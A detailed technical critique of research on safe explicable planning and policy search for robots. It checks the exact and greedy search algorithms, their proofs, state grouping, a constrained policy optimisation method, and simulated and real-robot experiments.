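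Dropping actions in this way never removes a feasible policy. Even if a policy acts optimally after taking a dropped action a in s, its return from s is at most Q*(s, a), which is below the bound. But some infeasible policies remain, because losses in return add up. In the two-detour example, each detour alone keeps 94 per cent of the best return, so neither is dropped at δ = 0.9, but together they keep only 88 per cent.

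Hanni and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2015 method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, which optimises several objectives in order of priority. That method uses a stricter factor in place of δ:

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ)

According to Hanni and colleagues, the limit on each step's loss allows for the worst case, in which the robot also chooses poorly at every later step. If each step loses at most (1 − γ)(1 − δ) of some fixed return, the discounted losses add up to at most 1 − δ of that return.

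When γ and δ are both 0.9, the stricter factor is 0.99. Putting the box at spot C yields only 93 per cent of the return from spot B, so the planner would drop C, even though it is feasible and more explicable than B. The two-detour example has no discounting, so the factor is 1 and the planner would drop both detours.

The stricter factor also doesn't always guarantee a safe result when applied as a fraction of the return. Suppose the only reward comes after 20 steps, and at each step the robot can choose an action with a 1 per cent chance of ending the task with no reward. Each such action keeps 99 per cent of the best return, so it passes the test. But a policy that chooses the risky action at every step keeps only 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, of the best return, which is below the bound of 90 per cent. The planner therefore has to check whole policies whichever test it uses, and the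 looser test has the advantage of not ruling out any feasible policy.

### Policy descent tree search

The search starts from the robot's optimal policy and works downwards:

1. Take a policy π from the list of those still to explore, which at first contains only the optimal policy.
2. Change its action in a single state s to another surviving action a, as long as this does not raise the robot's return. The test is Q^π(s, a) ≤ V^π(s), where Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking a once and then following π.
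3. Calculate the new policy's return in the robot's model from every state. If it breaks the bound in any state, cut that branch.
4. Otherwise, add the new policy to the list. Compare it in the human's model with the best policies found so far, and discard any policy that another dominates.
5. Repeat for all such changes and all policies on the list.

Cutting a branch is safe because changes of this kind cannot raise the return in any state. If the robot makes the change only the first time it reaches s and then goes back to π, it gains nothing, by the test in step 2. Making the change again on the second visit also gains nothing, and the same holds for every later visit. So once a policy falls below the bound in some state, every policy further down that branch also violates the bound there.

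In the two-detour example with δ = 0.9, the search starts with no detours and then tries each detour on its own. Both single-detour policies are feasible and dominate the starting policy in the human's model, but neither dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The next step down from either one is to make both detours, which breaks the bound from state 1, so the search stops with the two single-detour policies as the Pareto set.

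The published pseudocode omits a record of the policies already visited, which a working program needs. When two actions are equally good, each passes the test to replace the other, so without this record the search would swap them back and forth forever.

Hanni and colleagues also considered starting from the policy the observer expects most and improving the robot's return until it meets the bound. They rejected this simpler search because it can miss policies in the Pareto set.

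### Why the search misses nothing

To find the whole Pareto set, the search needs a path down to each policy in the set that passes only through feasible policies. Hanni and colleagues prove that such a path exists, using induction on the number of states in which a policy differs from the optimal policy π*. The proof is clearest when it covers every feasible policy, including those outside the Pareto set.

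If a feasible policy differs from π* in one state, the search reaches it in one step. The change cannot raise the robot's return, because π* is optimal.

Suppose the search reaches every feasible policy that differs from π* in k states, and let π_E be a feasible policy that differs from π* in k + 1 states. Switching π_E to the optimal action in all k + 1 states turns it into π*, which cannot be worse than π_E. If each switch on its own lowered the return, making them all together would lower it too. So at least one of the switches does not lower the return.

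The policy after that one switch, π, does at least as well as π_E from every state, so it is also feasible. It differs from π* in only k states, so the search reaches it. The search can then step from π to π_E, because undoing the switch cannot raise the return. If it did, π_E would be better than π in that state, but π does at least as well as π_E from every state.

The wording of the induction assumption matters because π may lie outside the Pareto set. The appendix proof states the assumption only for policies in the set, so it does not cover such a π. The sketch in the main text states it for all policies, including infeasible ones that the search never explores. Stating it for all feasible policies closes the gap without changing the method.

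Pruning actions beforehand does not remove any policy on the route, because these policies use only actions from π_E and π*. Pruning keeps the actions from π_E because π_E is feasible, and it keeps those from π* as long as no state has a negative best return.

The proof also shows why the search takes so much computation. Even when the Pareto set is small, the search visits every feasible policy and many infeasible ones that are a single change away from a feasible policy.

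### The small cliff world

The 16-square problem is a grid of four rows and five columns. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the three squares between them are the cliff. Hanni and colleagues ran the search on a MacBook Pro with a dual-core processor:

| Bound δ | Policies left after dropping actions | Policies evaluated | Minutes | Evaluated without dropping actions | Minutes |
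| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 256 | 256 | 0.3 | 8,448 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | about 262,000 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 8,448 | 4.8 |
| 0.93 | about 1.1 billion | 7,424 | 4.3 | 8,448 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | about 1.1 billion | about 149,000 | 90.3 | about 169,000 | 102.2 |
| 0.85 | about 1.1 billion | about 274,000 | 164.2 | about 313,000 | 184.4 |

At δ = 0.90, the search evaluated about 149,000 policies in an hour and a half to find the three in the Pareto set. At that rate, evaluating all 4.3 billion would take about five years, and evaluating the 1.1 billion left after dropping actions would take more than a year. Most of the reduction at this bound therefore comes from cutting branches. Dropping actions beforehand reduced the number of policies evaluated by 97 per cent at δ = 1 but only 12 per cent at δ = 0.90, where the search was much slower.

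The layout of the grid explains why the figure is 8,448 for all three of the tightest bounds. In eight squares of the top two rows, moving right and moving down are equally good. In the other eight squares, only one move is optimal. That makes 2^8 = 256 optimal policies. Another 8,192 policies have exactly one suboptimal action, for a total of 8,448. At all three bounds, the search appears to have accepted the optimal policies and rejected every policy with one suboptimal action.

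If so, the robot cannot make any detour at δ = 0.93 or above. From its starting corner it walks straight along the cliff edge, as it would if it ignored the observer. This is surprising, because the suggested bound of 0.957 was meant to permit the longest harmless detour. Without discounting, a detour of two extra steps from the start keeps about 98 per cent of the best return. The likely explanation is the discount factor, which the paper does not give for this world. Extra steps delay the reward of 100 at the goal, and with discounting that delay can lower the return far more than the steps themselves do. A designer who set δ from undiscounted returns, as the paper suggests, could get a planner that never departs from the shortest route.

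Loosening the bound from 0.93 to 0.90 makes the first detours feasible and increases the number of policies evaluated twentyfold. The search uses the human's model only to compare policies it has already reached, so it evaluates detours that no observer would expect. A designer who would accept any one policy from the set can avoid most of this work by using the paper's greedy search, which needed only 19 evaluations at δ = 0.90.

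The paper compares its exact search only with brute force. A mixed-integer linear programme, which McMahan lists among the exact methods for deterministic policies in constrained MDPs, might be a stronger competitor. It adds a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Those variables could also force x_R and x_H to describe the same policy without multiplying unknowns, and further linear constraints could apply the safety bound in every state. The programme would find one policy at a time and could still take exponential time in the worst case, but it could use the return in the human's model to rule out large groups of policies without evaluating each one.

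## Greedy and approximate search

The exact search took an hour and a half to find three policies in the small cliff world, and a designer may want only one. Hanni and colleagues therefore also propose a greedy search that returns a single policy, which takes less than a second on the same grid. For larger worlds, they group similar states and make the robot take the same action in every state within a group.

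Greedy search and state grouping both guarantee less than the paper claims. Greedy search can return a policy that another feasible policy dominates. Grouping states can also produce a policy that violates the safety bound, depending on how the planner checks the bound.

### Policy ascent greedy search

The search works as follows:

1. Start with the policy π that is optimal in the robot's model.
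2. Calculate the return of π in the human's model from every state.
3. Go through the states and their actions one at a time. Action a passes in state s if taking it once and then following π gives at least as high a return in the human's model as following π throughout.
4. For each action that passes, calculate the changed policy's return in the robot's model. Keep the change if the policy still meets the safety bound in every state, and otherwise undo it.
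5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy, and stop when a whole pass changes nothing.

In the handover example with δ = 0.9, the robot starts with a plan to put the box at B. Spot C is more explicable and keeps 93 per cent of the best return, so the search switches to C. Spot A is even more explicable but breaks the bound, so the search stops at C, which is the right answer.

Unlike the exact search, the greedy search uses the human's model to choose its next step, so it doesn't spend time exploring detours that nobody expects. Every policy it adopts is feasible. The policy's return in the human's model never falls in any state, even when the search changes several actions in one pass, because combining changes that don't lower the return individually doesn't lower it either.

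The loop in the published pseudocode never ends, because the robot's current action always passes the test against itself and the program counts this as a change. A small fix is to accept only actions that raise the return in the human's model. The test in the 2023 version by Hanni and colleagues had a more serious fault. It compared only the returns expected from the next state and left out the immediate reward, so the search could accept a change that made the policy less explicable. The 2024 version includes the reward.

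### Where the optimality proof fails

Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper states that the greedy search always returns a member of the Pareto set over states. The proof is by contradiction. If the search stopped at a policy that another feasible policy dominates, at least one action of the dominating policy would be an improvement on its own, so the search should not have stopped.

This reasoning is correct in an ordinary MDP. But here the search can make that single change only if the resulting policy is feasible. That policy may be infeasible even when the dominating policy is feasible, because the dominating policy may give up some of the robot's return in one state and make up for it in another.

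The following two-state task, which is not from the paper, is small enough to check by hand. Both models have a discount factor of 0.9, and δ is also 0.9.

| Action | Robot's model | Human's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, in state 1 | Ends the task with 10 | Ends the task with 5 |
| b, in state 1 | Gives 0.5 and leads to state 2 | Ends the task with 10 |
| c, in state 2 | Ends the task with 9 | Ends the task with 7 |
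| d, in state 2 | Ends the task with 10 | Gives 1 and leads to state 1 |

The best return in the robot's model is 10 from either state, so a feasible policy must earn at least 9 from both. There are four policies:

| Policy | Robot's model, from states 1 and 2 | Human's model, from states 1 and 2 | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a, d) | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5.5 | Yes |
| (a, c) | 10 and 9 | 5 and 7 | Yes |
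| (b, d) | 9.5 and 10 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| (b, c) | 8.6 and 9 | 10 and 7 | No |

The search starts from (a, d), the robot's optimal policy. Suppose it visits state 2 first. Switching from d to c raises the return in the human's model from 5.5 to 7 and gives a return of exactly 9 in the robot's model, so the search accepts c. In state 1, b would raise the return in the human's model from 5 to 10. But b now leads to c, and the return in the robot's model would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, which breaks the bound, so the search rejects b. On the next pass, going back to d would lower the return in the human's model and b would still break the bound, so the search stops at (a, c).

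The feasible policy (b, d) dominates (a, c), with a return of 10 from both states in the human's model. It is also the policy the observer would most expect if there were no bound, but the search did not find it.

To get from (a, c) to (b, d), the robot has to change both actions together, because switching only to b breaks the bound and switching only to d makes the policy less explicable. Dropping actions beforehand doesn't help, because it removes neither b nor c. The order in which the search visits the states does matter. If it visits state 1 first, it accepts b, then rejects c because the two together would break the bound, and ends at (b, d).

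The exact search avoids this problem because it evaluates both its steps and the bound in the same model. The greedy search chooses steps that improve the result in the human's model, but the bound applies in the robot's model, and a change that is better in one model can be worse in the other.

The search can miss a better policy even when the two models agree about what actions lead to. In the earlier two-detour example, each detour lowers the robot's return by 6 points and the bound allows a loss of 10. Suppose state 1 also offers a shorter detour, which lowers the robot's return by only 2 points and raises the return in the human's model by 14, compared with 15 for the long one. A search that visits state 1 first chooses the long detour, and adding the detour in state 2 would then exceed the bound. Its returns in the human's model are 115 from state 1 and 100 from state 2. Taking the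 short detour and then the one in state 2 is feasible and would have given 124 and 110. The search can't reach that policy because swapping the long detour for the short one, on its own, lowers the return in the human's model by 1 point.

### What the greedy search still guarantees

In both examples the search fails but still returns a feasible policy, so the robot still meets the designer's safety bound. From every state, that policy is also at least as explicable as the optimal policy the search started from. The only loss is the guarantee that no other feasible policy is better.

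The published results don't show how often this happens. In the small cliff world at δ = 0.90, the greedy search did return one of the three policies in the Pareto set. From the robot's starting corner, that policy scores 28.8 in the human's model, while the best of the three scores 37.1. So even when the theorem's conclusion holds, greedy search can give a designer who cares about one starting point a noticeably worse policy than exact search would.

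One precaution that takes little computation is to run the search several times, with a different state order each time, and discard any result that another dominates. This would have solved both examples, but the theorem still would not hold.

If the human's model has no loops, so that the robot can never return to a state, the planner can avoid the problem by fixing actions from the end of the task backwards. In each state, it considers the actions that still let the robot meet the bound and picks the one with the highest return in the human's model. It checks whether the robot can meet the bound by solving an ordinary MDP in which the robot acts optimally in every state whose action isn't fixed yet. Ties aside, no feasible policy can dominate the result. But the cliff worlds and the cave have loops, since the robot can retrace its steps.

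### Grouping similar states

The greedy search is fast in practice, but Hanni and colleagues point out that in the worst case it might have to examine a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states. Their large cliff world is a grid of 4 by 100 squares, with 301 states in which the robot has to act. With four possible moves in each state, the number of policies has 182 digits. The wumpus cave is only 5 by 5 squares, but each state also records the position of the wumpus and the coins collected, so there are 2,116 states and the number of policies has 1,274 digits.

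In state aggregation, the researchers choose by hand the features that make states similar enough to share an action:

| World | States | Groups | Grouped policies | Features include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cliff world | 301 | 10 | 4^10, about 1 million | Distance from the cliff, and whether the robot is along the edge or at either end |
| Cave with the wumpus | 2,116 | 15 | 4^15, about 1.1 billion | Direction of the wumpus, and which coins the robot has collected |

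The drawback is that the robot can't react to anything the features don't capture. If all the squares next to the cliff form one group, for example, it can't move away from the edge a third of the way along and come back later.

Hanni and colleagues argue that optimality, completeness and the safety bound still hold if the states in a group are "correlated" in the actions any policy chooses there. Their example is two states with equivalent positions in the task, where a reasonable policy should always take the same action. They leave groups whose states are only roughly correlated, or not correlated at all, to future work.

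That intuition is right for an ordinary MDP but can fail under a safety bound. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two identical floors with equal probability. On either floor, it can go straight to the goal for a return of 100, or make a detour that lowers the return to 94 in the robot's model and raises it to 110 in the human's. There is no discounting. The ride lowers the robot's return by 50, so the best return from the lift is 50, and δ = 0.9 requires at least 45. Detours on both floors would give only 44. A detour on one floor gives 47, which is feasible and more explicable than no detour. A planner that groups the two floors must choose both detours or neither, so it returns the policy with no detours, which the one-detour policy dominates.

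### Checking the bound on states or on groups

Both searches treat the groups as the new states, and a programmer could apply the safety bound to them in two ways.

The first option is to check the bound on the full model. The planner turns each grouped policy back into an action for every original state, calculates the robot's return from each state, and compares it with δ times the true best return from that state. Any policy the planner outputs meets the bound as originally defined, even if the search is greedy or the designer chose the groups badly.

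Grouping states weakens the optimality guarantee. The planner can guarantee at most the best policy that takes the same action in every state of a group, and there may be no feasible policy of that kind. The robot's optimal policy may need different actions within a group. The search then can't start from that policy, so it has no starting point that is guaranteed to be safe.

The exact search can also miss some feasible grouped policies. Changing a group's action changes it in many states at once, which can raise the robot's return from some states and lower it from others. Two such changes may each break the bound alone but meet it together. The search makes one change at a time, so it may never reach the combined policy. This cannot happen with ungrouped states, for which the search is proven complete.

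The second way is to build a smaller MDP from the groups by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities of their members, and to check the safety bound only in that MDP. This is faster, but the bound no longer applies to the robot's original states. Suppose a group has 100 squares and the best return from each is 90. A policy might keep that return from 99 of them and send the robot off the cliff from the last, for a return of −100. The average is 88.1, about 98 per cent of the best, so the policy passes at δ = 0.95.

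Averaging also distorts how the robot moves. If the 98 squares beside the cliff form one group, then in the smaller model a robot that always moves right has a 1 in 98 chance of reaching the end at each step, whichever square it is really on. The smaller model gives correct returns only if all states in a group have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each other group. If this holds in the robot's model, the bound carries over to the original states. Comparing explicability correctly requires it to hold in the human's model too.

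The published running times suggest that Hanni and colleagues used the full model to evaluate policies. The exact search took about 0.04 seconds per policy in the small cliff world at δ = 0.90 and about 0.65 seconds, 18 times as long, in the large one at δ = 0.95. The large world has only 10 groups of states, compared with 16 squares where the robot acts in the small one, but it has 19 times as many original states, which would explain the difference.

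The cave results are harder to reconcile with a full check against the true best returns. At δ = 1, such a check would require a single grouped policy to be optimal in all 2,116 states. That seems very unlikely, since a robot can't work out which way the exit is from the direction of the wumpus and the number of coins. Yet the planner found a policy at δ = 1, so the "best" return was probably the best that the grouped policies could achieve. If so, δ gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to. For example, if the best grouped policy achieves only 80 per cent of the true best return, δ = 0.9 guarantees 72 per cent of it.

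### Running times and set sizes

These are the results for both searches on the grouped states, after dropping actions that always break the bound:

| World | Bound δ | Policies evaluated, exact search | Minutes | Policies in the Pareto set | Policies evaluated, greedy search | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cliff | 1.00 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
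| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
| Cave | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cave | 0.95 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Cave | 0.93 | 179 | 4.1 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cave | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

The exact search again slows down sharply as the bound loosens, but the greedy search hardly does. In the large cliff world, the greedy search evaluated slightly fewer policies at 0.90 than at 0.95.

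At δ = 0.90 in the cave, the exact search took 42 minutes and returned 197 policies for the designer to choose from, more than a quarter of those it evaluated. The greedy search evaluated five policies in about 12 seconds. Dropping actions before the exact search left only about a thousand policies, and the search evaluated most of them, so comparing every remaining policy would have been nearly as good. Without that step, the exact search would have evaluated about 24,000 policies in six hours.

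These times also depend on how coarse the groups are. Splitting each of the cave's 15 groups in two would square the number of grouped policies, from about a billion to about 10^18. The greedy search would probably still be practical, but the exact search might not be. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the explosion of policies in complex worlds is still a problem for their methods.

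### How the robots behaved

In the large cliff world, the robot loses 1 point for every step in its own model. In the human's model, it loses 10 points for a step next to the cliff, 5 in the next row and 1 in the row furthest away. The robot's shortest route follows the edge and takes 101 steps, while the human expects it to use the furthest row, which takes 105. At δ = 0.95, the two searches chose different routes, both between the edge and the furthest row.

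In the cave at δ = 0.90, the policy chosen from the exact search's results collected both coins, as the robot's optimal policy does, but took a longer path and kept its distance from the wumpus. The greedy policy also kept its distance most of the way.

This comparison favours the exact search. The researchers picked the exact search's policy from the 197 policies because it had the highest average distance from the wumpus, whereas the greedy policy was the one the search stopped at. They also show only the most likely course of events under each policy. The wumpus moves partly at random, so the robot may sometimes run into it under either policy, and the paper doesn't report how often.

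### A test without dangerous expectations

In all three simulated worlds, the observer is more cautious than she needs to be. A planner with no safety bound would do what she expects, keep away from the cliff and the wumpus, and lose only time and a coin. The robot could still come to harm in these worlds, but it has no reason to seek out danger under either model. The simulations therefore show that the searches can find compromises and how long the searches take, but they don't test whether the bound stops a robot from doing something dangerous because people expect it.

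Such a test would be easy to set up by swapping the two models. In the small cliff world, the robot would then sometimes slip, but the observer would believe it never does. She would expect it to walk along the edge, where it has about an 11 per cent chance of falling at each square. The researchers could count the falls at each value of δ and compare them with those of a weighted-sum planner.

The dining-table trial was the only one in which the observer expected something unsafe, and it used the greedy search without grouping states. The paper therefore includes no test of grouping under such an expectation, although grouping is the step most likely to weaken the safety bound.

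## Learning safe and expected behaviour from feedback

The searches in the 2024 paper require a finite list of states and a complete version of the human's model. But a robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, and a designer rarely knows a user's beliefs in that much detail. Safe Explicable Policy Search, which Hanni and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes both requirements. It trains a neural network policy by trial and error and replaces the human's model with a score learned from people's feedback.

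The method limits safety costs separately from task performance. However, the limits apply only on average, and the robot can break them while it learns. In the published tests, the researchers also skipped the feedback stage and assumed a score instead of learning one from people.

### A floor in place of the weight

The method builds on the work of Gong and Zhang, who trained a robot to maximise its task return plus λ times an explicability score. Hanni and colleagues considered keeping that sum and adding limits on safety costs. They decided against it because λ is hard to set and guarantees no level of task performance. Instead, they look for the policy π that

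maximises J_u(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_i(π) ≤ d_i for each safety cost i

Here u is the surrogate reward, which scores how well each step of the robot's behaviour matches what people expect, and J_u is its expected discounted total. J_R is the same total for the task reward, and J_i is the total for the i-th safety cost, such as a cost for entering a dangerous area. The designer sets the floor d₀ and the limits d_i.

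The floor is easier to interpret than λ because it is in the same units as the task reward. If a delivery earns 100 points and loses 1 for every minute it takes, d₀ = 80 means deliveries may take up to 20 minutes on average, ignoring discounting. There is no similar way to read λ = 3. The separate costs also fix a fault of the 2024 safety bound, which allowed the robot a higher chance of harm when the task was more valuable.

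When all the totals depend on the same transition probabilities, the best policy for a given floor is usually also the best policy for some weighted sum. The designer sets the floor on task return, and the training program finds the weight on task reward needed to meet it.

### One set of transitions

To learn u, the designer would show people pairs of clips and ask which behaviour is more expected, as Gong and Zhang did. In theory, the result approximates

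u = log π_H(a | s) + log T_H(s′ | s, a) + constant

where π_H(a | s) is the probability the person gives to the robot taking action a in state s, and T_H(s′ | s, a) is the probability she gives to the outcome s′.

Her mistaken beliefs affect the score of each step, but the robot takes those steps in its real surroundings. The expectedness, the task return and the safety costs are therefore all averages over the same possible futures, and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained MDP. Each policy now has one set of visit counts instead of two, so a linear programme could again solve a small task with known transition probabilities, as long as the robot may choose some actions at random.

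Gong and Zhang's score also included two entropy terms, which measure how random the robot's choices are and how random their outcomes are. Each would need its own weight, so Hanni and colleagues drop them. The remaining score is close to the probability of the robot's behaviour in the human's model, a measure that Gong and Zhang had considered and rejected. A robot that maximises this measure always does the most expected thing. Dropping the term for random outcomes also helps because the original score slightly favoured places where outcomes were random, whereas the new one favours places where the person can predict what will happen.

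### Is it the same problem as safe explicable planning?

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Hanni and colleagues state that the new problem is equivalent to safe explicable planning. The two objectives do nearly agree if the person is right about what the robot's actions lead to. Suppose she is noisily rational in the usual sense, so that

log π_H(a | s) = β [Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)]

where V_H(s) is a smoothed version of the best return she thinks the robot can get from s, and Q_H(s, a) is the return she associates with taking a first. When we add these terms up along the robot's path, with discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel. That leaves β times the return in the human's model, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. Maximising one therefore maximises the other, apart from the preference for predictable outcomes.

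If the user is wrong about the outcomes, the values no longer cancel and the two objectives can conflict. In the napkin example, suppose she expects the robot to reach past the vase with probability 0.9 and to leave the napkin beside it with probability 0.1. She thinks the vase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling if the robot reaches past it, when in fact it always falls.

| Behaviour | Return in the human's model | Surrogate reward |
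| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach past the vase | About 10 | log 0.9 + log 0.001 = −7.0 |
| Leave the napkin beside the vase | 0 | log 0.1 = −2.3 |

Like the KL divergence, the surrogate reward penalises the reach because it is surprising. This gives some extra protection against accidents that people can see, but not against hazards that look harmless in a clip, such as a patch of floor that slowly damages the robot.

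The limits differ too. In the May version, the safe explicable planning problem has a floor on a single average return and separate cost limits. The 2024 paper has no separate costs, and its bound applies in every state. In a later version on the researchers' website, Hanni and colleagues call the two problems similar instead of "equivalent". They also point out that the 2024 bound works as a safety limit only if safety goes along with task performance, which isn't always the case.

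### One update of constrained policy optimisation

To train the network, Hanni and colleagues adapt constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method from 2017. It improves the policy in small steps, each of which should keep the robot within its limits. One update with a single safety cost works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate how much each action the robot took raised or lowered the totals of u, task reward and safety cost, compared with its usual behaviour in that state.
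3. From these estimates, calculate the gradients g, b₀ and b₁. They give the rate at which J_u, J_R and J_1 change as the network's parameters change.
4. Find the change of parameters x that maximises g·x, subject to

J_R + b₀·x ≥ d₀, J_1 + b₁·x ≤ d₁ and ½ xᵀHx ≤ ε

5. Apply the change and start again.

Step 4 treats every total as if it changed in a straight line, which is roughly true for small changes. The last condition keeps the change small. H is a matrix that converts a change of parameters into an approximate KL divergence between the old and new policies, and the set of changes that meet the condition is called the trust region. (The papers write δ for ε, but it has nothing to do with the safety bound.)

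In a toy network with two parameters, the trust region allows any step of length up to 1. The limits are d₀ = 0 and d₁ = 2.5.

| Raising this parameter by 1 | Expectedness | Task return | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First parameter | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second parameter | +4 | 0 | +1 |

The robot currently has a task return of 2 and a safety cost of 1.9. Without limits, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which raises expectedness by 5 points but takes the cost to 2.7. To keep the cost within its limit of 2.5, the second parameter can rise by at most 0.6, so the best permitted step is (0.8, 0.6). This step raises expectedness by 4.8 points, takes the cost to 2.5, and lowers the task return to 1.2, which is still above the floor.

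We get the same step by subtracting 1.75 points of expectedness for each unit of cost, then moving as far as the trust region allows. Each unit of the second parameter then adds 4 − 1.75 = 2.25 points, and (3, 2.25) points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6). So the program uses a weight, but recalculates it at every update.

A real network has too many parameters for the program to find the best step by trial. But the best step is always a combination of three directions, one each for expectedness, task return and cost, so the program needs only a few numbers for their sizes and overlaps. Hanni and colleagues derive a formula for four cases: both limits restrict the step, only the floor does, only the cost limit does, or neither does. In each case, the program has to maximise a function of one variable.

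According to the paper, CPO handles only one limit, so the paper's main technical addition is a formula for two, the floor and one safety cost. Each further limit would double the number of cases, so a robot with four safety costs and a floor would have 32. Hanni and colleagues tried a general-purpose solver instead and found it too slow, but they don't explain how they set up the problem for it. The May version also gives a reduced form of the problem with one unknown per limit and one for the trust region, however large the network. A standard solver should handle that form quickly, so adding limits may be less of an obstacle than the growth in cases implies.

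If the current policy already breaks a limit, the program takes the step within the trust region that most reduces the violation, regardless of the effect on expectedness. If the toy robot's cost had reached 2.8, the next step would be (0, −1). That step lowers the cost to 1.8, although 2.5 would have been enough, and reduces expectedness by 4 points. The calculation also leaves out any limit the policy still meets, so lowering the cost can push the task return below the floor. When the policy breaks both limits, the program calculates a step for each and combines them.

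The main text of the May version has a minus sign in the ordinary update where the appendix has a plus. The minus would make the robot's behaviour less expected at every step, so implementations should use the signs from the appendix.

### What the limits no longer guarantee

The limits here apply to averages over the situations the robot might start in, as in a standard constrained MDP, unlike the 2024 safety bound. A robot that earns 10 in nine out of ten starts and −80 in the other averages 1, so it meets a floor of zero. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that single runs can exceed a limit because the guarantee holds only in expectation. They suggest adding other risk measures or a shield, a separate program that overrides dangerous actions, like the one Inala and colleagues built for cars.

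The updates are also approximate, because the program estimates its totals from a limited number of runs, treats curves as straight lines and only approximates H. If the true cost is 2.8 but the sampled runs average 2.4, it won't take a recovery step. The papers include that step because an update can break a limit, even though they describe CPO as keeping the robot safe during learning. An untrained network may also start outside the limits. This does no harm in simulation, but a designer should be reluctant to let a robot start learning this way next to a person.

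In safe explicable planning, the robot's optimal policy normally meets the bound, so the planner can fall back on it. With separate costs, there may be no feasible policy, because the policy that does the task best may be too dangerous and every policy that is safe enough may fall below the floor d₀. The designer would then have to lower d₀, and Hanni and colleagues say it is difficult to choose how far.

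### PointGoal and PointButton

The researchers tested the method in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated worlds for robots that learn under safety limits. In PointGoal, a small robot must reach a goal in an area with hazard zones and fragile vases. The user knows about the vases but not the hazards, so the behaviour she expects can take the robot through a hazard zone.

In the May version, Hanni and colleagues compared four robots, with three training runs each. One learned from the task reward alone and another from the user's expectations alone. The third used Gong and Zhang's weighted sum, and the fourth used the new method, which adds safety limits. Both robots that used the user's expectations without safety limits drove through hazard zones. The weighted-sum robot had the highest safety cost and sometimes wandered about without reaching the goal. The robot with limits avoided the hazards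 and kept further from the vases. Its path was curved, but its task return was almost as high as the task-only robot's, because the task reward penalises distance from the goal and a curved path still makes progress.

The task-only robot also had a low safety cost in that version, which the researchers attribute to the layout. The later version uses λ = 2 in the weighted sum, counts only entering hazard zones as a safety cost, and has eight runs per method. The task-only robot also pushes a box out of its way. Hanni and colleagues report that all three comparison robots broke the safety limit in this version.

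None of those three had a safety limit in training, so the result mainly shows what the researchers said they aimed to show, that a robot needs one if its user doesn't know about a hazard. They also report that their robot met the user's expectations better than the others did. With perfect training this could not happen, because a robot trained only to meet her expectations should score at least as high as one that also has limits. The comparison robots used a different training algorithm, PPO, which may account for part of the difference.

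PointButton gives a fairer comparison, because every robot has the same kind of limit on safety cost. The robot has to reach a goal without touching gremlins, obstacles that move in fixed patterns. It can also press two buttons for a small reward. The user expects it to press both before going to the goal, but the detour lowers its task return. The researchers set d₀ = 0 and d₁ = 2.5 and again trained each robot three times. The behaviours below come from one example run:

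| What the robot maximised | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward | Went straight to the goal |
| User's expectations | Pressed both buttons, then went to the goal |
| Task reward plus 3 × user's expectations | Took a longer path to one button and went around it before going to the goal |
| User's expectations, with a floor on task return | Pressed the nearer button, then went to the goal |

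All four robots avoided the gremlins. The robot with a floor behaved as intended, doing part of what the user expected and skipping the part that would have taken it below the floor. The weighted-sum robot scored poorly on the task reward.

The comparison tests one weight against one floor. The researchers report that λ = 3 gave a reasonable balance in their experiments, but a smaller weight on the user's expectations might have produced much the same behaviour as the floor did. To show that the floor leads to better behaviour, and is not just easier to choose, they would have to vary both and compare the trade-offs. Both versions report the returns only as training curves. The May version describes the final policy as "sufficiently satisfying" the two requirements, but does not give the final task return or cost to compare with 0 and 2.5.

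### The UR5 table-setting trial

Hanni and colleagues used the dining-table setting again for a test on a real robot, a UR5 arm that passes cups to a user. The user expects the cups close to where he is standing, but the arm may tip over a glass in front of the robot when reaching past it. In the robot's model, a spill has a high safety cost. The researchers replaced the glass with an empty plastic bottle for the run in which they expected it to tip.

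The robot that optimized only for its task put the cup down next to the glass, and the one that followed the user's expectations tipped the glass over. The weighted-sum robot, which also had a safety limit, picked up the glass, moved it across the table, and then put the cup near the user. The robot with a lower bound on task return gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup in the same place. The researchers consider the push better because it takes fewer movements.

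Whether it is also as safe depends on how often a pushed glass falls over. The paper doesn't report this, the number of runs or the values of the limits. The trial also doesn't test the method's main advance, because the objects had preset positions and the arm moved between fixed points. For a discrete task this small, a linear programme could have found the best policy exactly, if the researchers had estimates of how often each action fails.

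### An assumed surrogate reward

In all three experiments, the researchers assumed a surrogate reward that already contained what the robot needed to know about the user. No participants compared clips or judged whether the final behaviour was what they expected. Hanni and colleagues leave a study with people to future work. The experiments therefore test the optimiser, but not whether it works with a score learned from people, which is likely to be noisier. The best evidence that such scores can be useful is still Gong and Zhang's driving study, which had no safety limits.

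If people compare pairs of equally long clips, adding the same amount to the score of every step doesn't change the difference between the clips' scores, so the program cannot learn that amount from people's answers. The amount matters when the robot can finish early. An extra point per step gives a 30-step route 20 more points than a 10-step one, which rewards the robot for taking longer. The designer would have to fix the amount some other way, for example by including clips of different lengths.

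People also need to see unsafe behaviour before they can say whether they expect it. The designer can show them simulated clips, but if the clips show the harm, viewers may learn about the hazard and change the expectations the designer wanted to measure. If the clips leave out the harm, viewers judge the behaviour without knowing its consequences.

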